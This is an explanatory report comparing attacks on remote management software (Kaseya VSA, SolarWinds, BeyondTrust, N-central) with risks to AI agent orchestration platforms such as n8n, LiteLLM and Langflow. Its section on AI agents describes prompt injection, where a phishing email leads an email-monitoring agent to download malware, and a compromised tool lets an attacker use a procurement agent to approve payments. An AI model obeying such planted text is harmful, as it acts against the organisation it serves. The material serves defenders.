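# What compromises of remote management software teach about centralized AI agent platforms

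## What do remote management tools and AI agent platforms have in common?

Remote monitoring and management (RMM) software lets one central server monitor, update and control many computers through a program on each. IT departments use it, as do managed service providers (MSPs), companies that run IT for many client organisations. AI agent platforms, which are newer, start and direct AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a database, a mailbox or a command line. The platforms also supply the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that the agents need to access those systems.

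Remote management tools and AI agent platforms both have a control plane, a layer that issues commands and sets permissions for the components that carry out the work. Anyone who takes over a control plane gains its access to those components, and attackers have repeatedly done this to remote monitoring and management (RMM) servers. Microsoft now also uses the term for AI infrastructure, after investigating break-ins at three AI systems.

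### One job through an RMM server

The *JCDC Remote Monitoring & Management Cyber Defense Plan* (2023), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the official US definition of RMM software. The software continuously monitors a machine's health and allows "remote unattended administration", which means an administrator can change the machine's security settings, applications and user accounts with nobody sitting in front of it.

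N-able's N-central is a typical example. Suppose a technician wants to delete old temporary files from 300 laptops overnight. As N-able's *Add a scripting task* describes, the technician uploads a script, or picks one from the server's repository, and chooses the account that will run it. One option is LocalSystem, a built-in Windows account with almost unlimited rights over the machine. The technician can choose a more limited account for the device, but if N-central cannot log in with it, the task runs under LocalSystem instead. The technician then selects the laptops, one by one or with a filter, and sets a time. The server holds the task until then. If a laptop is off, the task can run once it is back on. N-able leaves it to the technician to check the script for errors, because N-central does not.

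The RMM program on each laptop connects out to the server, as N-able's *Core Architecture* describes, and keeps a second channel open on which the server can signal that a job is waiting. The program then collects the job, runs the script and reports the result. Because the connection starts inside the client's network, the laptop needs no public address and the firewall needs no opening for incoming traffic. This makes the software easy to install, but it also means that a firewall built to block incoming connections does little to stop a harmful command from the server.

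Kaseya VSA, a competing product, works in much the same way. The steps of a job run under the System account by default, according to Kaseya's *Executing an Agent procedure as “User” executes it at “System”*. Kaseya's *Agent Configuration and Deployment* (2020) describes the program on the managed machine as a system service that runs even when nobody has logged in and that an administrator can hide from the user. A technician can also set a policy for a group of machines instead of scheduling jobs one at a time, and changes to the policy reach every machine in the group within 30 minutes.

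Some jobs run with even wider rights. N-central can send a task through a "probe", a program that manages a client's whole network from one Windows computer. According to N-able's *Scheduled Tasks*, the probe typically runs with domain administrator rights, which cover all the Windows machines the organisation manages as one group.

### How one server comes to sit above many clients

A dental practice with twelve employees has computers to patch and back up but not enough work for an IT department. An MSP can hire a few technicians, give them one RMM console and look after dozens of such practices. CISA cites a 2022 report that about 90% of small and medium-sized US businesses rely on MSPs. The MSPs rely on a smaller number of RMM vendors. This creates a chain from the vendor to the MSP, its clients and their employees' computers.

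The software reflects this arrangement. In Kaseya VSA, an "organization" typically stands for one customer, so a machine might be named jsmith.sales.chicago.acme, where "acme" is the client. N-central also holds many customers on one server. It stores each customer's scripts, settings and credentials separately, encrypts the credentials, and shows technicians only the customers they have permission to see.

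The customers' data sit on the same platform, and the platform's own software keeps them apart, which N-able calls "logical data separation". This is a reasonable defence against a technician who strays into the wrong account. It gives less protection against someone who controls the server, because the server enforces the boundaries. CISA is concerned about this second case, in which an attacker with a foothold in MSPs' servers can go on to reach the networks of thousands of small and medium-sized businesses.

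### Two meanings of "agent"

RMM vendors call the program on each managed computer an "agent". Kaseya says its agent exists "to carry out the tasks requested by the VSA user". It makes no plans and has no goals. "Endpoint program" is a clearer name and leaves "agent" free for AI agents.

An AI agent has more latitude. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), describe its parts in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A model, usually a large language model, interprets the situation and selects an action. It works with tools, outside data sources, a memory and some means of planning. The designer sets the agent's goal, its privileges and the conditions that start it ("triggers"). Some systems can also create sub-agents to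 handle parts of a task.

An endpoint program runs the script it receives, while an AI agent receives an objective, such as "minimise downtime for this server", and uses a model to work out the steps. Because the model also reads other text as it works, an attacker can plant instructions in that text for the model to follow. This attack is called prompt injection. The agencies' example is a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

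### One job through an orchestration platform

An orchestration platform is software that starts, directs and connects AI agents or automated workflows and supplies their credentials. One widely used example is n8n, which CyberScoop's *Researchers rush to warn defenders of max-severity defect in n8n* describes as an automation platform that connects AI agents, workflows and hundreds of other enterprise services.

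Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to ask where their refund is. The steps below follow n8n's *Enable queue mode*, which describes the set-up n8n recommends for large workloads, with an AI agent added to read the message and reply.

1. The customer's message triggers a workflow. The main n8n server creates a job but does not run it. It puts the job's identification number in a queue.
2. A worker, meaning a process that carries out the actual steps, takes the next number from the queue and looks up the workflow in the database.
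3. The workflow passes the message to the agent that deals with refunds. A fixed rule can make this choice, or another model can.
4. The agent's model reads the message and selects a tool, in this case a search of the shop's order records. The worker fetches the stored credential for the order system, decrypts it and runs the search.
5. The agent writes a reply, and the worker sends it using the credential for the shop's mailbox. The worker then saves the result and reports that the job has finished.

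Workers need access to credentials, even though the customer never sees them and the model doesn't have to have access to them. n8n therefore requires every worker to have the main server's encryption key. Adding ten workers for a busy season puts that key in ten more places.

Products in this field differ in what they control. An AI gateway routes requests from an organisation's applications to model providers and holds the providers' keys. LiteLLM, a common gateway, can issue "virtual keys" so that each team gets access without holding the real ones. A workflow engine such as Kestra runs steps that a person has laid out in advance, which may include calling outside systems or running commands. An agent platform lets a model choose at least some of the steps. Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, is one example.

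These products overlap. n8n, for example, began with workflows and now connects agents too. The security risk depends on what a given installation can do. An attacker who compromises a gateway that holds only model keys can steal data and run up large bills, while one who compromises an agent platform with access to email and payments can act in the organisation's name.

### Four shared properties

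| Property | RMM software | AI gateways and orchestration platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Standing authority over many systems | An endpoint program on every managed machine, ready for work at any hour | Lasting permission to use databases, mailboxes, model accounts and other services |
| Stored credentials | Device and administrator accounts, often for many clients | Provider keys, database passwords and access tokens for connected services |
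| Commands run without a second check | The endpoint program runs what the server sends | The worker runs the job it takes from the queue |
| Management interface often reachable from the internet | Technicians and endpoint programs connect from many networks | Users and outside services connect to start workflows |

Authority is "standing" when it persists between jobs. An MSP's server can command a client's laptops at any time, even when nothing needs fixing. AI agents often hold their permissions in the same way. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the hypothetical example of an organisation that puts an agent in charge of procurement, grants it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. Administrators commonly give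 software broad access once and don't review it again.

The absence of a second check is easiest to see in RMM software. In July 2021, attackers used a zero-day (a flaw that someone exploits or publishes before the maker has a fix) in Kaseya VSA to spread ransomware to MSPs' clients. Merry (2021), in *Kaseya VSA supply chain ransomware attack*, explained that VSA was targeted because client machines trust the server and perform whatever task it requests "without question". N-able tells customers to exclude N-central's programs from third-party antivirus scans so that the programs work properly, which removes a check that antivirus software might provide. CISA also notes that remote access software does not always trigger security tools, because it is a legitimate program doing what it normally does.

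Orchestration platforms leave more room for a check. A workflow in n8n can pause for a person's response, and the six agencies recommend human approval for high-stakes actions. But someone has to build that pause into the workflow, because by default a worker runs any job in the queue.

Internet exposure matters because an attacker can exploit some flaws just by connecting to the server. An authentication bypass lets someone use a system without logging in, and remote code execution lets an outsider run their own commands on the server. ThaiCERT's *N-able Releases Hotfix for Severe RCE Vulnerability in N-central* reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed systems, detected nearly 1,500 N-central servers. In January 2026, Shadowserver counted over 230,000 n8n instances, more than 105,000 of them vulnerable to a newly published flaw, according to Cybersecurity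 Dive. Censys, a company that runs similar scans, counted a little over 26,000 exposed n8n hosts, so the totals depend heavily on the counting method.

These figures don't show which tools are most dangerous, because a single N-central server may control thousands of computers at dozens of companies, while an n8n instance may belong to one hobbyist. The trend in AI platforms is clearer than the totals. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, over the nine months to mid-2026, Censys saw the number of exposed Langflow instances rise by 169% and the number of LiteLLM instances nearly double.

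Some of this exposure is avoidable. Endpoint programs have to reach their server from wherever they are, and an outside service that starts a workflow has to reach the platform, but neither needs the administrators' login screen. N-central lets administrators secure endpoint access and the login screen separately, although a new installation enables both. n8n can likewise route outside triggers to one set of servers and traffic for the editing screen to another. In an August 2026 alert about attacks on N-central, ASD's ACSC (2026) advised Australian organisations to review whether the interface had to be accessible from the internet.

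### Describing the damage

The blast radius of a component is everything an attacker can read, change or command after taking it over. For the endpoint program on one laptop, that is mainly the laptop and whatever its user can open, while for the MSP's server it is every machine of every client. Blast radius depends little on the component's size, so a small gateway with keys to six model providers can have a larger blast radius than a big file server.

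Credential concentration means storing the credentials for many systems where one compromise exposes them all. AI systems are prone to it because each new tool tends to require another key. The six agencies say agentic systems are attractive targets because they gather users' prompts, organisational data and the keys for connected services in one place.

The usual remedy is segmentation, which means dividing a system so that compromising one part does not give access to the others. An MSP could run one server for its hospital clients and another for everyone else, with different administrators and no shared passwords. The agencies recommend the same for AI agents, with high-risk agents in separate domains. Each division adds another installation to patch and monitor, and takes away some of the convenience of a single console, which was the reason for buying the software.

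RMM operators have had years to learn from attacks where their systems fail and which defences work. Operators of agent platforms have had much less time, and it is unclear how much of the RMM experience applies to them. The two kinds of software share a layout, but an endpoint program runs a script that a person wrote, while an AI agent acts on a model's interpretation of text that may have come from anyone.

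## How did attackers reach many organisations through one management tool?

On 2 July 2021, attackers took over Kaseya VSA servers belonging to fewer than 60 organisations, most of them managed service providers (MSPs). They used the control those servers already had over client computers to encrypt the files of roughly 800 to 1,500 businesses.

Criminals had done this on a smaller scale in 2019. Risk Based Security's *What is a Supply Chain Anyway?* (2021) reports that they used ConnectWise Control, a remote access tool, to compromise one MSP and then infected 22 town and county sites in Texas with ransomware. Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021) links both the Texas outbreak and the Kaseya attack to REvil, a group that develops ransomware and pays affiliates to spread it.

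### A flaw reported three months earlier

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a group of volunteer security researchers, found seven flaws in VSA in early April 2021. The attackers later used one of them, catalogued publicly as CVE-2021-30116, to get in. Sterk (2022), in *DIVD gives full disclosure in Kaseya case*, blames a serious design flaw in how VSA's endpoint programs proved their identity to the server. Broadly, an outsider could pose as one of those programs and get into the server without a password.

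DIVD reported the flaws to Kaseya on 6 April. The timeline in *DIVD-2021-00011* (Oudshoorn, 2021) shows that Kaseya began to release a fix for one flaw on 10 April and fixed three more on 8 May. Kaseya fixed CVE-2021-30116 on 26 June, 81 days after the report, but only on the servers it hosted itself. Customers who ran VSA on their own servers had no fix for it when the attack came six days later.

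DIVD had kept the details secret throughout. Breedijk (2021), in *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure*, explains that publishing them would have helped criminals, and that a warning to every customer would probably have leaked. But the secrecy meant MSPs didn't know they had a reason to take their servers off the internet. Breedijk calls Kaseya's response "on point and timely", but nearly three months is a long time to leave such a flaw in a server that can command thousands of computers.

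Good security practice would not have protected the MSPs either. Huntress (2021), a security company that helped many of the affected MSPs and kept a running log of the attack, heard from one that required two-factor login on every account and was one update behind. Two-factor login failed because the attackers skipped the normal login, and the latest update did not fix the flaw.

### From the server to the laptops

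Huntress' *The Hunt to Find Origins of Kaseya's VSA Mass Ransomware Incident* (2021) dates the first suspicious activity to 1:09 a.m. US Eastern time. After bypassing the login, the attackers used other weaknesses to upload files and run commands on the server.

From then on they used VSA much as a technician would. They created a job named "Kaseya VSA Agent Hot-fix", so that it looked like a routine repair, and sent it from the MSPs' servers to the managed computers. Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details* confirms that the attackers used the product's standard functions to deploy the ransomware, and reports no evidence that anyone had altered VSA's code.

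After the endpoint programs collected the job, it calculated the time left until 12:30 p.m. Eastern and waited that long. The computers began encrypting together, so nobody had a chance to learn from the first victims. Huntress discovered the timing by examining databases that affected MSPs had shared. Sophos had earlier noticed that the wait differed from victim to victim and thought it was random.

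When the wait ended, the job switched off the main protections in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. Other antivirus products might have caught the attackers' files, but Kaseya required customers to exclude VSA's working folders from scanning, and the job put the files in one of those folders. The malicious program inherited system-level rights from the endpoint program that started it. It then loaded the ransomware into an old but genuine copy of a Microsoft antivirus program, so the process that encrypted the victims' files had a valid Microsoft signature.

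According to Sophos, several antivirus products detected the ransomware despite the exclusions. Sophos also says its own tool for blocking mass encryption ignores folder exclusions, though it has a commercial interest in that claim. A scanner skips an excluded folder, but a tool that watches for thousands of files changing at once can still react.

Huntress also saw signs that the attackers disabled administrators' VSA accounts moments before the encryption began. If so, some MSPs lost access to their management tool just when they needed it to respond.

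REvil asked most victims for $45,000, rising to $90,000 after a week. For $70 million, it offered a key that would unlock every victim's files. Sophos found no sign that the attackers had tried to steal data, as many ransomware groups do to add pressure, and attributed this to the scale of the attack. The attackers still adjusted their approach to the size of the organisation, which suggests they had looked through the client records on the servers.

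### Shutdown and recovery

Kaseya learned of the attack at about 2 p.m. Within an hour it had shut down its hosted service, and it told customers to switch off their own servers. Kaseya (2021) claimed in a press release that its quick response saved thousands of businesses, but Huntress disagrees. The encryption had started at 12:30 p.m., so the shutdown came too late to reduce the number of compromised MSPs, and Kaseya itself said the hosted service was not vulnerable.

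Huntress's account of the timing is convincing for the first wave, but the shutdown may still have prevented later attacks, although nobody can say how many. DIVD's scans show that customers took the warning seriously. The number of VSA servers reachable from the internet fell from over 2,200 to fewer than 140 in 48 hours (Gevers, 2021, *Kaseya Case Update 2*).

Switching off the servers also left MSPs without their main tool for nine days. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* (2021) records that Kaseya released the fix and began restoring its hosted service on 11 July. In the meantime, CISA advised the MSPs' clients to install security updates by hand and keep backups disconnected from their networks.

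Huntress warned that if an MSP had switched off its server while malicious jobs were still in the queue, the server could send those jobs to more computers as soon as it reconnected. Kaseya supplied a script that MSPs could run to clear the queue before reconnecting.

Many victims waited longer for their files. *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack (2021)*, a case summary hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), reports that Kaseya announced on 23 July that it had received a universal decryption key from a "trusted third party". The House Oversight Committee (2021) later asked the FBI to explain press reports that it had held such a key for nearly three weeks. The FBI said it had withheld the key to avoid alerting the hackers to a planned operation against them. REvil's platform went offline before the operation could begin.

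US prosecutors charged a Ukrainian man, Yaroslav Vasinskyi, with carrying out the attack. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya* reports that police in Poland had arrested him in October 2021. A US court has since sentenced him.

### How many businesses did each MSP expose?

The published counts differ, mainly because each organisation counted the victims it could see. On 5 July, Kaseya first reported that about 50 customers had been breached and 800 to 1,500 businesses affected. Its incident report then gave upper limits of 60 customers and 1,500 businesses. Channel Futures, a trade publication, reported that about 35 of the 50 customers were MSPs; the others were organisations that used VSA for their own computers. Huntress was tracking about 30 MSPs, and Merry at Sophos counted more than 70.

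| Count | Direct victims | Businesses reached through them | Businesses per direct victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaseya, 5 July | About 50 customers | 800 to 1,500 | 16 to 30 |
| Kaseya, incident report | Fewer than 60 customers | Fewer than 1,500 | About 25 |
| Channel Futures, MSPs only | About 35 MSPs | Up to 1,500 | Up to 43 |
| Huntress, cases it tracked | About 30 MSPs | Well over 1,000 | More than 33 |
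| Merry, from Sophos's evidence | More than 70 MSPs | More than 350 | About 5 |

Sophos's figure of 350 is almost certainly too low as a total, since Huntress found well over 1,000 affected businesses among the clients of fewer than half as many MSPs as Sophos counted. Sophos was reporting its own evidence while the attack was still unfolding, and probably saw only some of the clients. Its count of 70 MSPs is harder to explain, because Kaseya put the total number of direct victims at no more than 60.

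Kaseya's total is also uncertain. Security experts quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) thought it was too soon after a holiday weekend for the company to know the full impact. Nine months later, Sterk, writing for DIVD, put the total at more than 1,500. A reasonable estimate is between 25 and 45 businesses per MSP.

Some MSPs exposed many more. At one of them, Progressive Computing, the attack encrypted 2,500 computers across 80 clients and 200 sites at the same time, according to Huntress' *How Progressive Computing Combated a Large-Scale Cyberattack*. That is about 31 computers per client. If the other victims had a similar number, 1,500 businesses would have had fewer than 50,000 computers in total, so REvil's claim to have infected more than a million devices looks heavily inflated.

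The number of businesses affected does not measure the harm very well, because most were small but a few were large. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed most of its 800 stores over the weekend because its cash registers had stopped working. The attack affected businesses in at least 17 countries.

The Kaseya attack could have reached many more organisations. Kaseya had about 17,000 MSPs among its customers, and the direct victims made up less than 3% of the 2,200 or more servers that DIVD could reach from the internet. Huntress looked into why the attackers hit so few. The attackers may have needed information specific to each server that they could get only from a computer they had already compromised, but Huntress found no proof of this or of any other explanation it considered.

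### Three routes of entry

The Kaseya attackers exploited a flaw in servers that Kaseya's customers ran. They had to attack the servers one by one, but each server gave them access to a whole set of clients.

Attackers can also start with the vendor and tamper with an update. The best-known example is SolarWinds Orion, a product for managing and monitoring networks. According to ENISA (2021), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, attackers got into SolarWinds's network and inserted malicious software into Orion during the build process, when a company turns source code into a finished product. Customers installed the update themselves, and because it carried a valid certificate, anyone who checked that it came from SolarWinds would have found nothing wrong. ENISA lists the attacker as APT29, a group that many governments and researchers connect to Russian intelligence.

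The attackers went on to exploit only a small fraction of the organisations that installed the poisoned update. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed it. In February 2021 the White House said that the attackers had gone further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly one in 165 of those customers. The attackers who poisoned CCleaner, a clean-up program for PCs, were even more selective. Risk Based Security reports that people downloaded the poisoned version 2.27 million times in 2017 and that about 1.65 million copies contacted the attackers, who then targeted only 40, all at technology companies.

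The REvil affiliate instead encrypted the systems of entire client lists at once. The attackers chose differently because their goals differed. Spies want a few valuable targets and need to stay hidden, and each extra victim raises the chance that somebody notices. A ransomware group announces itself anyway and can demand a ransom from every victim. An intruder in a management tool may therefore have access to far more organisations than it visibly harms, and even those that seem unharmed have to check their systems.

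Stealing a key from the vendor is a third way in. In December 2024 the US Treasury told Congress that attackers had obtained a key BeyondTrust used to secure the cloud version of its remote support service. Treasury technicians used the service to help staff. With the key, the attackers could override the service's security, connect to some employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. The Treasury attributed the attack to a group backed by the Chinese state.

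ENISA describes a similar theft from Mimecast, an email security company, which came to light in January 2021. The attackers stole a certificate that Mimecast had issued and that customers used to connect their Microsoft 365 accounts to its servers. Because the certificate made the attackers look like Mimecast, they could intercept those connections and reach the accounts without sending customers any malicious software.

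Sometimes attackers steal an administrator's login, which requires no flaw in the RMM software and no access to its vendor. Sophos investigated a case in which an email about ScreenConnect, another RMM tool, led an MSP's administrator to a fake login page. The attackers captured the administrator's credentials and used them to launch Qilin ransomware against the MSP's customers. The phishing sites in this campaign could also get around two-factor login by collecting session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in.

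### Was Kaseya a supply-chain attack?

Early reports called the Kaseya incident a supply-chain attack, and within hours some security researchers objected. Risk Based Security says the objections grew once it became clear that nobody had inserted a malicious update at Kaseya. It favours a definition by the journalist Ax Sharma, which requires the attacker to interfere with how the software is made. Kaseya, unlike SolarWinds, does not fit this definition, because the attackers exploited a mistake already in the code.

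Sonatype's *Kaseya Ransomware* (2021) defines a supply-chain attack more broadly, as one that targets a supplier in order to reach its customers. A business that pays an MSP and gives it access to all its computers is relying on a supplier, whatever the technical details. The CCDCOE summary also concludes that Kaseya was a supply-chain attack, but it cites only Sonatype's article for this, so it adds little independent support.

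ENISA counts an incident as a supply-chain attack only if it includes an attack on a supplier and a second attack that uses the first to target a customer. Its list includes Kaseya but excludes a campaign against users of Centreon, an IT monitoring tool, in which attackers exploited outdated servers run by customers and never compromised Centreon itself.

These two decisions are hard to reconcile with what Kaseya later reported. ENISA published its analysis in July 2021, while investigators were still working out what had happened, and described a flaw in Kaseya's own systems and an update sent from Kaseya. According to Kaseya's incident report, the attackers broke into customers' servers, which makes the case look much more like Centreon.

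Whether the attack meets ENISA's definition depends on which company counts as the supplier. The attackers did not compromise Kaseya, but they did compromise the MSP and then used it to attack the MSP's clients. A dental practice that is a client of the MSP could therefore correctly say that the attack meets the definition, while the MSP, whose supplier is Kaseya, could correctly say that it does not.

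The route an attacker took matters more than what the attack is called, because different routes call for different defences, and some of these conflict. ENISA advises customers to test updates before installing them. Testing can reveal a malicious update, but customers who spend weeks testing an urgent security fix leave a known flaw unpatched in the meantime. Checking an update's signature shows that it came from the vendor, but this would not have helped against the SolarWinds malware, which was signed, or against a job sent from an MSP's own server.

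| Route | What the attackers compromise first | Does prompt updating help? | Other useful defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the customer's server (Kaseya) | Each customer's server | Yes, once a fix exists | Keep the server's login screen off the public internet |
| Poisoned update (SolarWinds) | The vendor's build process | No, it installs the malware sooner | Test updates; watch for unusual connections from the server |
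| Stolen vendor key (BeyondTrust, 2024) | A credential held by the vendor | No | Cancel the key quickly; limit what the vendor's service can reach |

A poisoned package of LiteLLM, the AI gateway, belongs in the second row.

Clients of an MSP have fewer options, since they can't patch the MSP's server or inspect the vendor's code. Whatever route the attackers take, the client sees a trusted program doing something harmful. CISA's advice to clients therefore focuses on limiting that trust. It recommends that they restrict the MSP's accounts to the systems it manages, monitor its connections themselves, and keep backups that nobody can reach over the network. Such backups would have helped most in July 2021, because they work even after every other check has failed.

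### The pattern since 2021

Attackers still use this approach with smaller RMM products. In 2025, criminals using the DragonForce ransomware got into an MSP's SimpleHelp server. Sophos found that they used it to collect device names, user lists and network details for several of the MSP's clients before the ransomware attack. They also stole data as well as encrypting it, whereas REvil's affiliate had not tried to steal any.

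One client had Sophos's security software and monitoring service, and Sophos blocked the attack there. The MSP and its clients without that service lost data and had files encrypted. This is Sophos's account of its own success with a single client. But it fits the Kaseya evidence, because a harmful command from the management server still has to run on the client's computer, where an independent security tool can stop it.

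In June 2025, CISA warned that ransomware groups had been exploiting unpatched SimpleHelp servers since January. In its main example, attackers used a utility billing software company's SimpleHelp installation to reach the company's customers. A software supplier that uses a remote tool to support its customers can expose them in the same way as a managed service provider.

In 2026 attackers again targeted BeyondTrust's remote support product, formerly called Bomgar, this time through a flaw in the software. On 6 February the company released fixes for the flaw, CVE-2026-1731, which let an outsider run commands on the server without logging in. Unit 42 (2026), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found more than 16,400 exposed and vulnerable installations. On 13 February CISA added the flaw to its list of those under active attack.

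Huntress' *Threat Advisory* (2026) reports two bursts of attacks, the first from 12 February, involving at least ten organisations, and the second from about 3 April. On 14 April, attackers used the Bomgar system of a dental software company to spread ransomware to three other companies. The next day they compromised a powerful Bomgar account at an MSP, and defenders isolated 78 businesses to keep the attack from spreading.

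The figure of 78 counts the businesses at risk, and Huntress saw the attackers go further at only four of them. When Huntress (2026) repeated the figure in its monthly summary, it left out the four, so a reader could easily think the attackers had broken into all 78. The isolation may have stopped the attackers at the other 74, or they may have only just started. Huntress does not say which. Those 74 businesses still faced an interruption and a search for intruders who may never have reached them.

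The attackers in these incidents also set up ways to keep their access. At the MSP, they created a new account with control over a client's whole Windows network and installed AnyDesk, another remote access tool. In other cases they installed ScreenConnect or Atera. Fixing the flaw in Bomgar would not have removed the account or these tools.

Huntress did not confirm how the attackers got in. It considers CVE-2026-1731 the likely cause, because the malicious activity came from the Bomgar program and the affected organisations were running outdated versions. If that is right, a fix had been available to these organisations for more than two months, whereas Kaseya's customers had no fix to install.

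## Why did patching not end the attacks on N-central?

Between 2 August and 6 September 2026, N-able released four urgent updates, or hotfixes, for its RMM product N-central. During those weeks attackers still broke into a server that had every fix then available, and in November they began exploiting a new set of flaws. Each hotfix closed some ways into N-central and left others open. Many customers installed the fixes late, and the fixes did not remove intruders who were already inside. N-central servers also kept so little evidence that investigators could not always tell which flaw the attackers had used.

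| Date (2026) | Event | N-able's response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | N-able finds an attacker exploiting an unknown flaw | Hotfix 1 on 2 August |
| 6 August | N-able finds a related way in | Hotfix 2 the same day |
| 4 September | Huntress starts investigating a break-in at a fully patched customer | Hotfix 3 on 5 September |
| 5–6 September | A researcher reports another flaw, already exploited | Hotfix 4 on 6 September |
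| 9 November | A researcher publishes 33 alleged flaws with exploit code | Hosted service offline the same day, new hotfix on 10 November |
| 12 November | Attackers start exploiting one more flaw | Hotfixes on 16 and 21 November |

### Fixes that missed another way in

N-able discovered the first attack through Adlumin, its service for detecting intruders in customers' networks. N-able's *N-central Security Update* (2026) of 10 August explains that a flaw let the attacker gain administrator access to an N-central server without logging in. N-able registered the flaw as CVE-2026-18556 and on 1 August advised customers to upgrade. A day later it registered a second flaw, CVE-2026-18577, and released Hotfix 1.

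The public record for the second flaw attributes it to an incomplete patch for the first, as does Rapid7's *CVE-2026-18577* (2026). Sophos' *N-able N-central exploitation results in RMM tool deployment* notes that N-able had not directly confirmed this. N-able did acknowledge that the flaw affected every version of N-central, including some that had at first seemed safe.

N-able's *N‑central Security Update* (2026) of 4 August called Hotfix 1 "comprehensive". Two days later the company found a related way in and released Hotfix 2, which customers needed even if they had installed Hotfix 1. The *2026.3 HF2 Release Notes* (2026) present the new fix as a response to attackers who were changing their techniques. The notes also tell customers that the notice is not a duplicate of the previous one, evidently because N-able worried that people would ignore it.

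The September flaws were new. The security company Huntress began investigating on 4 September, after attackers compromised a customer whose N-central server was fully up to date (*Rapid Response*, 2026). Huntress found that an outsider could combine two flaws to create administrator accounts on the latest version. N-able fixed both in Hotfix 3. Within a day an independent researcher had reported CVE-2026-86218, which let an outsider run commands on the server without logging in, and N-able replaced Hotfix 3 with Hotfix 4.

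Huntress considers the pair of flaws it found completely distinct from the August flaws, and N-able says that CVE-2026-86218 is unrelated to that pair. Attackers and researchers had therefore found at least three separate ways to take control of the same server in five weeks. A serious mistake in any interface that accepts outside connections can give an attacker control, and even a fully patched server has fixes only for the flaws its maker knows about.

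The August attacks drew researchers to N-central, and people who search a large program closely usually find flaws. The run of discoveries therefore doesn't prove that N-central is less secure than its competitors.

### Thirty-three flaws at once

On 9 November the researcher Sean Bales published 33 alleged zero-days in N-central, with exploit code, under the name Able2Shell. Mascellino (2026) reports in *N-able Rushes Out N-central Fixes After 33 Zero-Days Go Public* that Bales had tested them on a version N-able had not yet released and expected most or all to work on earlier versions. Some of the flaws may therefore have already been present when customers installed the August and September fixes.

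N-able took its hosted service offline that day and told customers with their own servers to keep them off until they could update. *N-able N-central Able2Shell* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the hosted service was still down at 7 p.m. US Eastern time. N-able released a hotfix on 10 November, and by the next day it had upgraded the hosted servers and brought them back online.

The hotfix covered seven catalogued flaws, which N-able described as the most critical, but the company did not explain how they corresponded to the 33 on Bales's list. *Hackers Target N-central Zero-Days as N-able Rushes Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that N-able had fixed the flaws that attackers could exploit without logging in. Fixing those first was sensible, but customers had to wait for the other fixes while the exploit code was public.

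N-able (2026) complained in its update that nobody had responsibly disclosed the flaws, and Bales confirmed to Mascellino that he had not reported them. He argued that publishing flaws forces vendors to fix them quickly. John Pagliuca, N-able's chief executive, replied that it gives attackers a head start. The events support both. N-able released a hotfix in about a day, whereas Kaseya's customers were still waiting for theirs 87 days after DIVD's private report. But the security company WatchTowr saw attempts to exploit the N-central flaws on its decoy servers the first night.

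Another flaw, 4EverAble2Shell, followed, and it could give an outsider complete control of the server. *Hackers Exploit New N-central Zero-Day Hours After PoC Publication* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers were using it within hours of its publication. The attack depended on an old programming interface that N-central still supported. N-able removed that interface in its hotfix of 16 November. Removing the interface is more dependable than repairing one mistake in it, because removal also eliminates any other mistakes in the old code.

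N-able had also disabled N-central's built-in remote control in the hotfix of 10 November. Beaudet (2026), in *Cybersecurity Threat Advisory*, found that remote control was still blocked on 19 November, as was the connection to Intune, Microsoft's device management service. This limited what an attacker could do with a compromised server, whichever flaw they had used, but it also left MSPs without a tool they use to help clients for at least nine days.

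### How quickly customers patched

N-able updates the servers it hosts, but customers who run N-central on their own servers have to download and install each fix themselves. On 3 August, the day after Hotfix 1 came out, Huntress twice counted the unpatched servers it could reach among its partners and customers.

| Time on 3 August (US Eastern) | Hosted servers unpatched | Self-hosted servers unpatched | All servers unpatched |
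|---|---|---|---|
| 12:45 a.m. | 55.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2:15 p.m. | Almost none | 28.6% | 13.6% |

The unpatched shares of 55.6% and 13.6% can't be compared directly, because the first covers only hosted servers and the second also includes self-hosted ones. Among hosted servers, the unpatched share fell from more than half to almost none in thirteen and a half hours. More than a quarter of self-hosted servers were still unpatched that afternoon, but Huntress published no earlier figure for them, so its counts don't show how fast those customers were acting.

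The figure of 55.6% may also overstate the danger. N-able says it deployed a "mitigation" to its hosted servers on 2 August, and N-able's *N-central 2026.3 Hotfix 1* (2026) told hosted customers to expect a schedule for the upgrade itself. In September, N-able again described hosted servers as already patched but due for an upgrade later. If Huntress judged servers by version number, it may have counted some protected servers as unpatched.

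Self-hosted customers had no such help. N-able's *N-central 2026.3 Hotfix 4* (2026) lists the versions that can be upgraded directly to the hotfix, and customers on older versions had to upgrade twice. N-able released Hotfix 3 on the Saturday of the US Labor Day weekend and recognised that many customers were short of staff then. An MSP that called in a technician to install it needed the technician again on Sunday for Hotfix 4. In November, N-able told customers to update the endpoint programs and probes as well as the server.

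### Remote control under the name "MSP Support"

After gaining administrator access, the August attackers opened their own sessions in Take Control, an N-central feature that lets a technician see and operate a client's computer remotely. They therefore had little need for malicious software to reach clients' computers.

Huntress found the traces in Windows event logs. Each log showed a connection by "MSP Support", the default username for genuine Take Control sessions, followed by the start and end of a session. A technician doing routine work would have left much the same entries. Take Control also writes its own log files on the managed computer, but Huntress warns that finding them does not prove an attack, because legitimate sessions create them too. N-central's default settings therefore made the attackers' sessions look like ordinary support work, a disguise the Kaseya attackers had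 created themselves by presenting their job as a routine repair.

The attackers' internet addresses also revealed little about them. Huntress found that the first four addresses N-able published came from Mullvad and NordVPN, commercial services that hide a user's real address. Blocking those addresses helped only until the attackers switched to others, and the growing list in N-able's later updates suggests they did.

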